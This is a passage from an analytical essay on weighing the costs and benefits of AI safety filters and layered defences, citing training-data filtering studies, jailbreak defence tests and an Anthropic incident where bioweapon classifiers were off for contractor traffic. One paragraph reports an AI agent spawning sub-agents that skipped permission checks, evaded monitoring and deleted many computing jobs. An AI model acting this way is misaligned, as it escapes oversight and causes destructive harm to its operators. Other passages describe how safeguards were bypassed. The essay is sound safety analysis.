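If switching is expensive, it matters which option is current practice. *Calculating the Expected Net Benefit of Sampling for Survival Data* distinguishes between approving a treatment while researchers collect more data and withholding approval until they have finished. Waiting can be better if adoption has large unrecoverable costs or if doctors would find it hard to switch patients back, but patients may go without a better treatment in the meantime. Large upfront costs can justify waiting even when the decision is reversible, according to *An Efficient Method for Computing Expected Value of Sample Information*.

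Suppose installing the company's filter costs 6 million dollars on top of its running cost, the expected reduction is 0.3 points, and a larger test will finish in two months. If the company waits, it gives up two months of expected gains, worth 1 million dollars, but saves the 6 million if the test shows that the filter isn't worth having. It should therefore wait if it thinks the chance of the test showing this is more than one in six.

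Claxton's rule can handle this objection if the company counts installation and removal as costs and treats waiting as a third option.

### What a filter costs

The filter's running cost is the easiest to measure, but there are others.

| Cost | What a team can measure | What it will probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Computing and delay | Bills and response times | Users who give up waiting |
| Refused legitimate requests | How often the filter blocks a sample of harmless requests | What each refusal costs the person who asked |
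| Lost usefulness | Benchmark scores with and without the filter | Tasks that no benchmark covers |
| Engineering complexity | Hours spent on maintenance | Later changes that take longer or cause faults |
| Staff attention | Hours spent reviewing alerts | Other problems that those staff would have noticed |
| False assurance | Very little | Precautions that people relax because they trust the filter |

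If wrongly refused requests cost users 200,000 dollars a month, the break-even effect rises from 0.2 to 0.24 points. False assurance could cost more. If another team relaxes its own checks because the system has a filter, and this raises the harm rate by 0.1 points, there will be 1,000 more harmful answers a month, or half a million dollars of harm. With both costs included, the filter has to lower the harm rate by 0.34 points to be worth keeping. That is well below the 1 point the team measured but clearly above the sceptic's estimate.

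Managers tend to pay more attention to costs they can see. *Adoption of innovative and evidence-based practices for children and adolescents*, an interview study of state-supported mental health clinics in the US, found that some managers considered the costs of a new treatment with little or no thought to its benefits. Managers could easily judge the filter the same way, because the company gets a bill for it every month but nobody records the harmful answers it prevents.

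If a budget leaves the benefit blank because nobody has measured it, readers will probably treat it as zero. Zero is also an estimate, and it fits the company's data slightly worse than a 1-point reduction does. The budget should instead show the range of possible benefits and the 2,000 harmful answers a month that the filter has to prevent.

Supporters of a filter can make the opposite mistake by assuming its unmeasured benefit is large enough to justify keeping it, especially if the harm it is meant to prevent is serious.

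### Raising the cost of a harmful answer

Suppose each harmful answer costs 50,000 dollars instead of 500. The break-even effect falls by a factor of a hundred:

1,000,000 dollars ÷ 50,000 dollars per harmful answer = 20 harmful answers a month

20 harmful answers ÷ 1,000,000 requests = 0.002 percentage points

The standard error of the company's test is 550 times the break-even effect. Detecting an effect that small with 80% power would take about 1.1 billion prompts per arm, so no realistic test can show whether the filter reaches break-even.

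The usual error rates make little sense when mistakes have serious consequences. *For a proper use of frequentist inferential statistics in public health* gives the example of a metal detector. Researchers often accept a 20% chance of missing a real effect, but nobody would accept a detector that missed 20% of the people carrying weapons.

At 50,000 dollars per harmful answer, a 1-point reduction is worth 500 million dollars a month. If the filter could only help or do nothing, a one-in-500 chance of a 1-point reduction would justify its cost. But the filter might also increase harm, and a one-in-500 chance of a 1-point increase would cancel that benefit. The running cost therefore hardly matters, and the decision depends on whether the filter does more good than harm on average. The company should spend much more time looking for ways the filter could backfire than negotiating a lower price.

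The company should also check how it arrived at 50,000 dollars. If one harmful answer in a thousand does 50 million dollars of damage and the rest do almost none, the average is 50,000, but nearly all the benefit of a filter comes from stopping the rare, damaging answer. A filter that stops only the others is nearly worthless, even if it cuts the attack success rate by a third.

### Tiny probabilities of vast harm

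Some filters are meant to prevent a disaster that may never happen. If the disaster would cost 10 billion dollars, a filter that costs a million dollars a month breaks even by lowering the monthly probability of the disaster by one in 10,000. If it would cost a trillion dollars, one in a million is enough. Few people can say whether a filter lowers the risk by one in a million, which would justify the cost, or by one in a billion, which would be worth only 1,000 dollars a month.

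A risk that is small per request can be large across many requests, so its small size per request is not enough reason to dismiss it. If each of the million risky requests had an independent one-in-a-million chance of leading to a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster in a month would be 63%.

When a probability is still tiny after everything is added up, its source matters. Accident records, a mechanism with checkable steps, or independent forecasts from many people can all support a small probability. The forecasters in the laboratory survey put the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 at 0.3%. That figure is rough, but none of them chose it to justify a particular filter. A supporter who starts from "nobody can rule it out" has no number, and can choose whatever probability makes the filter look worthwhile.

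The company should also look for equally speculative harms that the mitigation might cause. A filter that blocks questions about viruses might prevent an attack, or it might slow down scientists who are responding to an outbreak. If the company can't tell which is more likely, the two possibilities roughly cancel out, but not if there is good evidence for one and only speculation about the other.

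Strong evidence of a risk doesn't justify every measure against it. Money spent on one measure could pay for another that lowers the risk more. *A precautionary public health protection strategy* considers whether governments should reduce exposure to magnetic fields from power lines, which might cause childhood leukaemia. The disease is terrible, but the benefit of reducing exposure appears small and uncertain, and large reductions would be expensive. The paper concludes that only inexpensive measures are justified.

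In my view, a tiny probability should decide the matter if it has independent support, the answer stays the same when the probability is ten times smaller, and the money has no better use. Expected value may understate the case for caution. A company can average its losses over many ordinary decisions, but the company and the victims may not survive a disaster to benefit from later ones. Some people would therefore follow a different rule, which is to set probabilities aside and guard against the worst case.

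### Removing weapons knowledge from training data

Developers face this kind of choice when they decide whether to remove dangerous information from the text used to train a model. A model that never learned how to make a weapon can't explain it to a user who gets past its safeguards or to someone who steals the model.

In 2026 Jerry Wei, who works on safeguards at Anthropic, explained on X why the company had decided that filtering training data was a poor fit for chemical and biological weapons risks. Removing only very specific information had relatively little effect on what the models could do, and Wei expected this problem to grow as AI systems rely more on searching for information and less on what they learned in training. Broader filtering gave mixed results. Doing better would probably have meant removing a very wide range of biology and chemistry, which would make the models much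 less useful to scientists. Anthropic preferred classifiers that check requests and answers, because it can update them quickly when new attacks appear.

The reasoning follows the form of the expected-value rule, since it weighs a small benefit against a large loss of usefulness. But Wei gave no figures for either, so outsiders can only compare the account with published experiments.

Anthropic had published one of these itself. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, trained pairs of models from scratch, one on ordinary text and one on text from which a classifier had removed documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They tested both with multiple-choice questions from WMDP, a public benchmark of knowledge related to such weapons. Accuracy fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would give 25%, so filtering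 removed a third of what the model scored above chance:

(33.7 − 30.8) ÷ (33.7 − 25) ≈ 33%

This effect was detectable, since the researchers give a margin of only 0.4 points for each score. The null result was in the tests of prose, code, mathematics and general knowledge, where they found no significant drop. That doesn't prove that filtering did no harm to these abilities, and they describe the mathematics results as noisy.

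Their experiments also show how hard it is to predict whether a filter will work. Of their classifiers, a prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best at recognising harmful test documents written by an AI. But when they added it as a second check on real training text, the model trained on the filtered text showed slightly more knowledge of weapons than one trained without filtering.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, got much stronger results on biology. Before training models with 6.9 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns, they removed documents containing terms associated with biological threats from the training data. In one version, a classifier rechecked some of those documents. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed for training. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered model on unrelated tasks, but scored near chance on biological-threat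 questions when they had to judge each possible answer without seeing the others.

The researchers used this format because models can often guess the answers to multiple-choice questions. On WMDP's biology questions, always picking the longest answer gives 46% accuracy. Both of Anthropic's models scored below 46% on the company's selection of questions, so the 2.9-point drop is a crude measure of how much dangerous knowledge the filtering removed.

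O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material. The models resisted 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as earlier defences had withstood. But when the researchers gave the models a passage containing the answer, they could use it. This supports Wei's worry about models that can search for information.

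Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. Their models were too small to show dangerous abilities, so they used medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. With token filtering, their largest model, which had 1.8 billion parameters, handled medical text only as well as a model trained on unfiltered data with 1/7,000 of the compute. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. Both methods became more effective as the models grew.

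| | Chen and colleagues | O'Brien and colleagues | Rathi and Radford |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they removed | Documents about weapons | Documents about biological threats | Tokens about medicine |
| Largest model | "Medium", exact size not given | 6.9 billion parameters | 1.8 billion parameters |
| Effect on the targeted knowledge | Lost a third of its score above chance | Near chance in the stricter format | Near chance on two medical exams |
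| Effect on other abilities | No significant drop | No drop observed in unrelated abilities | Slightly worse at biology |

These experiments don't refute Wei. None of them tested a leading model with search tools, and Rathi and Radford acknowledge that much larger models might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that a filter misses. But the other two studies suggest that the small effect in Anthropic's 2025 experiment came partly from its filtering and testing methods, and that a better filter might have a much larger effect.

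### What Anthropic's account leaves out

Kyle O'Brien, who co-led *Deep Ignorance*, welcomed Wei's account but wanted more evidence before changing position. O'Brien asked whether Anthropic had run the experiments or extrapolated from simpler ones, and whether it had used a plain list of banned words or several stages of filtering. It was also unclear whether the tests resembled textbook questions or were practical tasks designed by experts.

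O'Brien also asked how much harmless but related knowledge the models had lost, and whether Anthropic had tried to restore it. In O'Brien's project, replacing the removed documents with general biology text had prevented most of the damage. If Anthropic didn't try this, it may have overestimated how much a broad filter would reduce the models' usefulness.

I think Wei's case against broad filtering is plausible, because it would place a real burden on scientists and classifiers offer another way to reduce the risk. His case against narrow filtering is weaker, because calling an effect "relatively small" isn't enough to reject a measure without knowing its break-even effect, which could be very low for weapons that might kill thousands of people. Anthropic's own results also suggest that narrow filtering has few drawbacks. It could still be a poor choice if it takes staff away from better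 defences or leads people to trust the model too much, but Wei didn't make that argument.

Filtering may also be hard to reverse once a developer has trained a model on the filtered text. Rathi and Radford found that this may be less serious than it sounds. A developer could teach the model the missing material fairly efficiently, although an attacker would still find it expensive. The developer could then offer the filtered model to the public and the full one to approved scientists. O'Brien suggested a similar arrangement, which would avoid much of the loss that worries Wei.

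The benefit also depends on who controls the model. Anthropic's models are closed, meaning the company runs them on its own computers and can put classifiers around them. Anyone can download an open model, run it privately and remove its safety training. O'Brien argued that reasonable people can disagree about filtering for closed models, but that open models have little else to stop an attacker from extracting the information they contain. Even if Anthropic's decision was right for Claude, it might not be right for an open model.

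### Gross disproportion

Claxton's third premise is that a dollar of needless cost and a dollar of avoidable harm are equally bad. British safety law is designed to give more weight to the harm. Employers must reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable". In *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about a miner's death, the Court of Appeal explained that this means taking a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes.

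In the terms of the running example, the company would have to keep the filter unless

cost of the filter > F × expected harm avoided

where F is a number greater than 1. The law doesn't fix F, and people generally expect it to be higher for more serious risks. The table shows what different values would mean for the filter, at 500 dollars per harmful answer.

| F | Break-even effect (points) | Harmful answers the filter must prevent per month | Harm avoided at break-even |
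|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the expected-value rule) | 0.2 | 2,000 | $1 million |
| 3 | 0.067 | 667 | $333,000 |
| 10 | 0.02 | 200 | $100,000 |

With F at 3, the company could have to spend $1 million to prevent about $333,000 of harm. An economist would object that the money might prevent more harm elsewhere. The objection is serious if the company would spend the savings on a better defence, but often it wouldn't.

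There are two good reasons to tilt the comparison in the filter's favor by a factor of 3. First, the company that makes the calculation also pays for the filter, while other people suffer most of the harm, so it has a motive to underestimate the benefit. Second, costs are easier to measure than benefits, and the tilt partly makes up for the benefits that nobody counted.

The tilt can't justify keeping a filter that the company expects to do nothing, because multiplying a benefit of zero still gives zero. It can also count the same concern twice. If the company has already raised the cost of a harmful answer from 500 to 50,000 dollars out of caution, and then applies a factor of 10, the break-even effect drops to 0.0002 points. The company should decide whether the 50,000 dollars is its best estimate of the harm or already includes a margin for caution.

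For training data, the rule would make a narrow filter harder to reject, because Anthropic would have to show that the filter's costs were several times its expected benefit. Anthropic could still reject a broad filter that removed much of biology, since the lost research might itself lead to deaths.

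## Removing one layer among several

A filter can only stop attacks that the system's other defences miss, so its value depends on what else is running. If the company's filter stops a third of attacks, it cuts the harm rate from 3% to 2% and prevents 10,000 harmful answers a month. If other defences had already lowered the rate to 0.3%, the same filter would cut it only to 0.2% and prevent 1,000 harmful answers a month, half as many as it needs to prevent to be worth keeping.

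A filter's stand-alone effect is how much it lowers the harm rate when it is the only defence. Its marginal effect is how much the harm rate rises when the company removes the filter and keeps the other defences.

### The marginal effect of a layer

Suppose an attack has to get past several layers, and each layer stops a fixed share of the attacks that reach it, whatever those attacks have already got past. Layers like this are independent. If the base rate is the harm rate with no layers at all, then

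harm rate without this layer = base rate × share the other layers miss

harm rate with this layer = base rate × share the other layers miss × (1 − share this layer catches)

Subtracting one from the other gives

marginal effect = base rate × share the other layers miss × share this layer catches

The stand-alone effect is the same product without the middle term, which shrinks with every layer the company adds.

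Take five layers that each stop 70% of attacks that would otherwise succeed 10% of the time. Any four of them miss 0.3⁴, or 0.81%, of those attacks:

stand-alone effect = 10% × 0.7 = 7 percentage points

marginal effect = 10% × 0.0081 × 0.7 ≈ 0.057 percentage points

The table shows what happens as the company removes layers. The number of requests and the cost per harmful answer are the same as before, and each layer costs a million dollars a month to run. The number of prompts is how many a test needs for 80% power.

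| Layers running | Harm rate | Harmful answers per month | Prompts per arm to detect the removal of one more layer | Monthly cost of layers and harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.024% | 243 | 26,000 | $5.12 million |
| 4 | 0.081% | 810 | 7,700 | $4.41 million |
| 3 | 0.27% | 2,700 | 2,300 | $4.35 million |
| 2 | 0.9% | 9,000 | 680 | $6.5 million |
| 1 | 3% | 30,000 | 190 | $16 million |
| 0 | 10% | 100,000 | – | $50 million |

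### One null result per layer

A team might test each layer by switching it off while the other four run. With 400 prompts per arm, the team would almost certainly get five null results, and in about two-thirds of such tests neither arm would produce any harmful answers. If the team then dropped every layer with a null result, it would drop all five, and the harm rate would rise about 400-fold.

Larger tests would not prevent this mistake. Each layer's marginal effect is 0.057 points, well below the break-even effect of 0.2, so even if the company knew these effects exactly, each layer would look like a waste of money. But the calculation for each layer assumes that the other four stay. Removing all five would save 5 million dollars a month and cause about 50 million dollars of harm.

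At these prices, the company should remove only two layers. Removing a third layer would add 6,300 harmful answers a month, causing over 3 million dollars of harm. If each harmful answer cost 50,000 dollars, even the fifth layer would prevent 28 million dollars of harm a month, and the company should keep all five.

Retesting after every removal is safer, because each removal has a larger effect than the last, but it is still risky with small tests. With 400 prompts per arm, a team that kept removing layers until it got a significant result would have about an 80% chance of getting down to two layers and about a one in three chance of getting down to one. As with repeated non-inferiority tests, each step looks harmless on its own, but here the later steps do far more damage than the earlier ones.

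### Testing layers alone and in groups

Detecting the effect of one of these layers takes 190 prompts per arm when that layer runs alone and 26,000 when the other four are also on. The Frontier Model Forum reports that developers test mitigations both individually and together. Individual tests help them locate a weak component. Combined tests better reflect real use and can expose faults that appear only when components interact.

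A team can also switch off several layers at once. Removing two of the five raises the harm rate to 0.27%, which takes about 3,800 prompts per arm to detect, and removing three takes about 940. In a test environment, the team can instead turn each layer on or off at random for every prompt. Each prompt then provides information about all five layers, and about 2,300 prompts in total would be enough to detect the average effect of any one of them.

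Switching off a layer can give a misleading result, however large the sample, because another layer may take over its cases. *Deletion Is Not Substitution*, a 2026 paper on defences against prompt injection, describes a typical design in which fixed rules handle the obvious cases, another layer catches reworded attacks, an expensive model classifies borderline cases, and a default blocks anything still unresolved. If the team switches off the expensive model, the default may block all its cases. Detection doesn't fall, so the model looks useless, even though it may have been letting legitimate requests through.

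*Deletion Is Not Substitution* (2026) found that in 16 of 19 layered defences, the components had been tested by removing or isolating them. It recommends also replacing a component with a stand-in that always gives the same answer. If the stand-in lets everything through, for example, the team can see how many attacks the real model's judgement stops.

### A limit for the whole system

Even with better tests, separate teams could each remove a layer in the same month. To prevent this, the company needs a limit on the harm rate of the whole system, and every removal has to keep the rate within that limit. With a limit of 0.1%, the company could remove one of the five layers but not two.

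*An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions*, from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, covers changes to a nuclear plant's licence conditions. The risk assessments behind these decisions estimate plant-wide quantities, including how often the reactor core would be damaged. A 2018 revision added guidance on defence in depth, the practice of having several layers of protection, so a low overall estimate isn't the only consideration.

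Checking whether a system meets the limit takes a lot of testing. By the rule of three, the company would need 3,000 prompts without a harmful answer to show that its rate of harmful answers is below 0.1%. The system with four layers is below the limit, but it would pass that test only about 9% of the time. The company would need a much larger test, or would have to estimate the total rate from tests of separate layers.

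### Layers that are never to blame

Supporters of a useless layer can use the same arithmetic to defend it, explaining any null result by saying that the other four layers left it nothing to do. If the supporters of all five layers argue this way, the company will never remove any of them, and each team may relax its own standards because it trusts the others.

Testing the layer with the others turned off settles most of these arguments. With 400 prompts per arm, a layer that stops 70% of attacks would show a significant benefit 98% of the time. If the test shows no significant benefit, the layer's supporters need to name the attacks it is meant to stop, so the team can test it on those.

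*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) reports this kind of test on seven defences against jailbreaks, using an automated attack that builds new prompts from its most successful ones. A classifier cut the attack success rate from 74% to 3%. A defence that combines the model's answers to altered copies of a prompt lowered it to 65%, and the other five had no clear effect. Stronger layers cannot explain those five null results, though the defences might have shown some benefit against a weaker attack. The classifier's result also depended on the attack, since a different kind succeeded against it 19% of the time with a thirtieth of the search budget.

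### Layers that fail together

Real layers are rarely independent. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, give the example of ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten techniques fail together one time in ten billion. If the techniques always fail on the same occasions, all ten fail together 10% of the time, as often as one would alone.

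Most cases fall in between. Suppose some attacks get past all five of the company's layers, perhaps because they use a code that no layer can decode. Each layer still stops 70% of attacks overall, and the layers are independent for attacks outside this group.

| Share of attacks that beat every layer | Harm rate with five layers | Harm rate with four layers | Marginal effect of one layer (points) |
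|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.024% | 0.081% | 0.057 |
| 1% | 0.12% | 0.17% | 0.052 |
| 10% | 1.00% | 1.02% | 0.017 |
| 30% | 3% | 3% | 0 |

If the layers share a weakness to 1% of attacks, the harm rate is five times as high, and adding more layers with the same weakness could not bring it below 0.1%. If they share a weakness to 30% of attacks, the company could remove any four layers without doing any harm.

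Testing each layer alone can't reveal a shared weakness, because each layer lowers the harm rate by 7 points in every row. Switching off one layer at a time doesn't help much either, because the marginal effect is tiny whether the other layers are excellent or merely redundant. Testing the whole system on 400 prompts does distinguish the extremes, since it should produce about 12 harmful answers if the layers all fail together and probably none if they are independent.

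The failures of the seven jailbreak defences tested in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* overlapped. Predictions based on tests of each layer alone underestimated the attack success rate against several layers together in every comparison precise enough to judge. The combined layers also refused 83% of harmless requests, compared with a predicted 60%. Much of the overlap probably arose because some harmful answers are easier to get out of the model than others. Allowing for this removed 71% of the association between defences other than the classifier. The paper could not show that working in similar ways made any two defences fail together.

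Dung and Mai expect similar methods to share weaknesses. They compared seven techniques for making AI systems safe against seven conditions under which a technique might fail. Training on human ratings, training on AI ratings and having a weaker supervisor train a stronger model shared almost all of their failure modes. The comparison, which they call exploratory, rests on their judgement rather than on experiments. Their advice, though, follows from how failure probabilities combine. A technique that fails more often can add more protection than a reliable one if it fails on different occasions from the other layers. A company that has to drop a layer should therefore first consider the one whose failures overlap most with those of the others, which may not be the weakest.

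### Eleven months without classifiers

In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed in its *Risk Report* that it had accidentally run part of its traffic without one of its main safety layers, the classifiers that block help with biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the classifiers did not run from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms where contractors give feedback on Anthropic's models. About 50,000 people had access, most of whom could hold open-ended conversations with the models, and they generated around 133 million exchanges.

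A setting meant for internal use had turned off the classifiers. It had also turned off the record of what they would have flagged, so Anthropic could look for misuse only by reviewing the transcripts.

Anthropic had a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5, check every message people sent during the period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same systems, and 378 came from red-teaming exercises, in which testers deliberately try to get harmful answers. Staff read the other 62 transcripts and a random 30 from the red-teaming exercises. They found no clearly concerning misuse, but a handful of conversations might have had both harmless and harmful uses.

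The red-teaming transcripts deserved closer review. Anthropic acknowledges that an attacker could probably have got a job at one of the contracting firms, and that a red-teaming role would have given them what they needed. If none of the 30 sampled transcripts was concerning, up to 34 of the 378 could still have been, at the 95% confidence level.

The review could also have missed a project spread over many conversations. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary by the security blogger thezvi, notes that Anthropic wants to keep customers' data for 30 days partly because the separate requests in a weapons project may each look harmless. Anthropic argues that the risk is limited because serious help would take repeated use over weeks, and most of the contractors' conversations were short. thezvi is less sure, because an attacker who is stuck on one step might need only one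 good answer.

### Why finding no misuse says little about the classifiers

Even a flawless review would have been weak evidence about whether the classifiers are worth having. The contractors were there to do a job, and few people want to build a biological weapon. If one person in a million would try, there is a 95% chance that nobody in a group of 50,000 would. Anthropic should therefore have expected to find no misuse, however useful the classifiers are. The 133 million exchanges make the evidence look stronger than it is, because they came from only 50,000 people.

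The public includes people for whom the classifiers are more likely to be needed. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*, reports that Anthropic's systems blocked a request for help with a grant application for research intended to make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Anthropic described the case in its *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026. The case shows that people do make worrying requests, but not how much harm the block prevented.

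A few of the contractors were also untrustworthy and exploited a flaw to get a key that let them use models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, those models included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable, with no classifiers blocking biological content. The Next Web reports that Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip.

### Gaps that nobody notices

The contractor case is much better evidence about gaps in coverage. A test measures how well a layer works on the traffic that passes through it. If a wrong setting let 1% of the company's requests skip all five layers, the harm rate would be about 0.12% instead of 0.024%, about the same as with a shared weakness to 1% of attacks. Prompts sent through the normal route would never reveal that requests were skipping the layers.

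Anthropic lost several protections at once. The same setting disabled both blocking and logging. In a 2025 description of its safeguards, Anthropic said it manually vets users it exempts from the classifiers, including checking that their organisations are legitimate. But outside firms vetted the contractors, and many of those firms could not have screened out the attackers Anthropic had in mind. Multiplying the failure rates of blocking, review and vetting as if they were independent would have badly underestimated the risk.

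Anthropic concluded that other, similar problems it doesn't know about are now more likely. It also raised its estimate of the risk in February 2026 from "very low" to "low", because its report at the time had not considered the contractor platforms. thezvi thinks this is the right worry, and expects that many people who claim to have beaten the classifiers found a way around them instead.

In a similar incident from the same report, old instructions led an AI agent to start further agents that skipped permission checks and weren't covered by Anthropic's monitoring. Staff found out only when one of these agents deleted a large number of computing jobs. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes new controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections.

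A company can look for such gaps by regularly testing every route into the system, including those for staff and contractors, with a few requests that its classifiers should block. The check has to raise an alarm when no block is recorded, because a fault that also disables logging would otherwise look like a day with nothing to block.

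## Choosing when no single probability can be trusted

To weigh the filter's cost against its expected benefit, the company needs a probability for each possible effect. Its two engineers gave different probabilities, and after the same test, one would drop the filter and the other would keep it. More evidence sometimes settles such a disagreement. If it doesn't, the company can look for a way to choose that doesn't depend on one person's prior.

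### Ellsberg's urns

Economists speak of risk when people know the probabilities, as in roulette, and of ambiguity when no single set of probabilities is well supported. *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961) gives the classic illustration, in which two urns each contain 100 balls, all red or black. Urn A has 50 of each colour, but the player does not know how many of each are in urn B. The player picks an urn and a colour, and wins $100 if a ball drawn at random from that urn has that colour.

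Many people don't care which colour they bet on but would rather bet on urn A than urn B. No probabilities fit these choices. Someone who prefers black from A to black from B must think black has less than a 50% chance in B, and the same reasoning applies to red. But every ball is red or black, so the two chances have to add up to 100%.

In the leading theory of the time, by the statistician Leonard Savage, a rational person acts as if they had a definite probability for everything. Ellsberg replied that many reasonable people don't act that way here and don't want to, and that their choices are deliberate and orderly.

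### Where the company's ambiguity comes from

The company has several defensible priors, including the sceptic's, based on filters in general, and the optimist's, based on similar filters. Climate scientists have the same difficulty. The econometrician Manski (2026) writes in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* that several dozen groups run their own climate models and that past data don't show which is best. He recommends considering several credible models when choosing a policy, without merging them into a single forecast. The company could similarly keep both priors.

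Ambiguity can also come from gaps that a larger test wouldn't fill. Suppose a huge test shows that the filter cuts the attack success rate by exactly 1 percentage point, but 5% of real requests are of kinds that the test left out. Then

overall reduction = 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × reduction on the untested requests

If the company assumes nothing about the untested requests, the reduction on them could be from −100 to +100 points, and the overall reduction from −4.05 to +5.95 points. If it assumes that the filter changes their success rate by at most 10 points either way, the overall reduction is between 0.45 and 1.45 points. Every value in that range is above the break-even effect of 0.2, so the company can keep the filter without settling on a probability. Stronger assumptions give sharper conclusions that are harder to believe, a trade-off Manski calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility.

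The company's actual 95% interval for the reduction runs from −1.2 to +3.2 points. Subtracting the break-even effect gives a net effect between −1.4 and +3.0 points, which ranges from a loss of $7 million to a gain of $15 million a month.

Using this interval as the list of possibilities is a simplification, because the true effect could lie outside it and values near the middle fit the data better than values at the ends. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026), a survey of this field, treats sampling noise and gaps in what the data can show as different problems, and they can call for different decision rules.

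### Comparing worst cases

The maxmin rule is to choose the option whose worst outcome is best. Outcomes here are measured against having no filter, so dropping the filter always counts as $0. Keeping it could lose the company $7 million a month, so under this rule the company drops it.

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, developed a version for people with several priors, who judge each option by its lowest expected result under any of them. This explains the choices in Ellsberg's experiment. If urn B could contain any mix of colours, the lowest expected win from betting on either colour is $0, compared with $50 from urn A. For the company, the lowest expected result of keeping the filter is a loss of $150,000 a month, under the sceptic's prior, so the company again drops the filter.

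The paper, published in a journal in 1989, derives the rule from a list of conditions on a person's preferences. The most distinctive condition is a liking for hedges, meaning that someone who is indifferent between two bets should like a mixture of them at least as much as either one. For example, a player who tosses a fair coin to decide which colour to bet on in urn B has a 50% chance of winning whatever the urn contains, which is as good as betting on urn A.

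Worst-case reasoning counts against the filter, although people often expect it to favour safety measures. The worst case is that the filter backfires. Even if backfiring were impossible, the filter might do nothing and still cost a million dollars a month. By this reasoning, any filter that costs money and might be useless should be removed, however much good it might do.

### Counting total harm

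The answer can change if the company counts all the harm it might face, instead of only the difference the filter makes. Suppose the company doesn't know whether the threat is mild or severe, and the filter works only against a severe one.

| Threat | Harm rate without and with the filter | Monthly cost of dropping | Monthly cost of keeping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 1% and 1% | $5 million | $6 million |
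| Severe | 6% and 3% | $30 million | $16 million |

The worst case is now $30 million without the filter and $16 million with it, so a company that follows maxmin keeps the filter. If the threat is mild, the company pays a million dollars for no benefit, but only the worst case counts under maxmin.

If the severe threat comes from experts who know how to get around the filter, the answer changes back.

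| Threat | Harm rate without and with the filter | Monthly cost of dropping | Monthly cost of keeping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 3% and 2% | $15 million | $11 million |
| Severe | 6% and 6% | $30 million | $31 million |

The company now drops the filter because doing so saves $1 million in the severe case, even though keeping it would save $4 million in the mild one. Maxmin therefore favours a precaution only if it works in the worst case.

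### Minimax regret

In 1951 Savage proposed another rule, minimax regret, which is to choose the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. Regret is the gap between what the chosen option gives and what the best option would have given in the state that turns out to be true.

| | Result if the filter cuts harm by 3.2 points | Result if it raises harm by 1.2 points | Worst result | Largest regret |
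|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | +$15 million | −$7 million | −$7 million | $7 million |
| Drop | $0 | $0 | $0 | $15 million |

A company's regret is $15 million a month if it drops a very good filter and $7 million if it keeps a harmful one, so under this rule it keeps the filter. It would also keep the filter under the engineers' two priors, because keeping it loses at most $150,000 in expectation, while dropping it could give up the $5.4 million that the optimist expects from it.

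Minimax regret gives the same answer whether the company counts total harm or only the filter's effect, because it compares options within each state. The largest regret from keeping the filter is $1 million in both tables of mild and severe threats. The largest regret from dropping it is $14 million in one table and $4 million in the other.

### A weight for optimism

The economist Leonid Hurwicz suggested, also in 1951, that people should take both the best and the worst outcome into account:

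score = α × best outcome + (1 − α) × worst outcome

Here α is a number from 0 to 1 that measures optimism. When α is 0, the rule is the same as maxmin. Dropping the filter scores zero, and keeping it scores 15α − 7(1 − α) million dollars, which is positive if α is above 7/22, or about 0.32.

This makes the role of attitude explicit, but the company can't use the test to determine what α should be. Two managers who agree on every fact can reach opposite decisions if one sets α at 20% and the other at 40%.

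### Filtering two-thirds of the traffic

The company doesn't have to treat all its traffic alike. If it filters a share f of requests and the costs and benefits are proportional to that share, its regret in millions of dollars is

if the filter cuts harm by 3.2 points: 15 × (1 − f)

if the filter raises harm by 1.2 points: 7 × f

Filtering more requests lowers one of these and raises the other, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal:

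f = 15 ÷ (15 + 7) ≈ 68%

The largest regret is then $4.8 million a month, compared with $7 million if the company filters everything. Manski derived this kind of split for doctors and governments choosing between two treatments, and he compares it to not putting all one's eggs in one basket. If the filter's million-dollar cost stays the same whatever share of traffic is filtered, filtering 68% of traffic is still best, but the largest regret rises to $5.1 million.

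A company that follows maxmin gains nothing from splitting, because any filtered traffic makes its worst case worse.

The 68% depends on treating the ends of the interval as firm limits. If sampling noise is the only problem, minimax regret usually leads to an all-or-nothing choice. But if the data also leave a gap that more sampling can't close, there may be many solutions, according to *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (2023). *Treatment Choice, Mean Square Regret and Partial Identification* (2023) instead squares regret, which gives large regrets more weight, and finds that the best policy is then always a split. The company shouldn't read much into the difference between 68% and, say, 60%.

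### When splitting is unacceptable

Splitting works badly against attackers who can try again. Suppose a certain attack always succeeds unless the filter is on, and the filter always stops it. If the company filters a random 68% of requests, someone who sends the attack five times has an 85% chance of getting through at least once. Choosing which accounts to filter, instead of which requests, helps only if attackers can't easily open new accounts.

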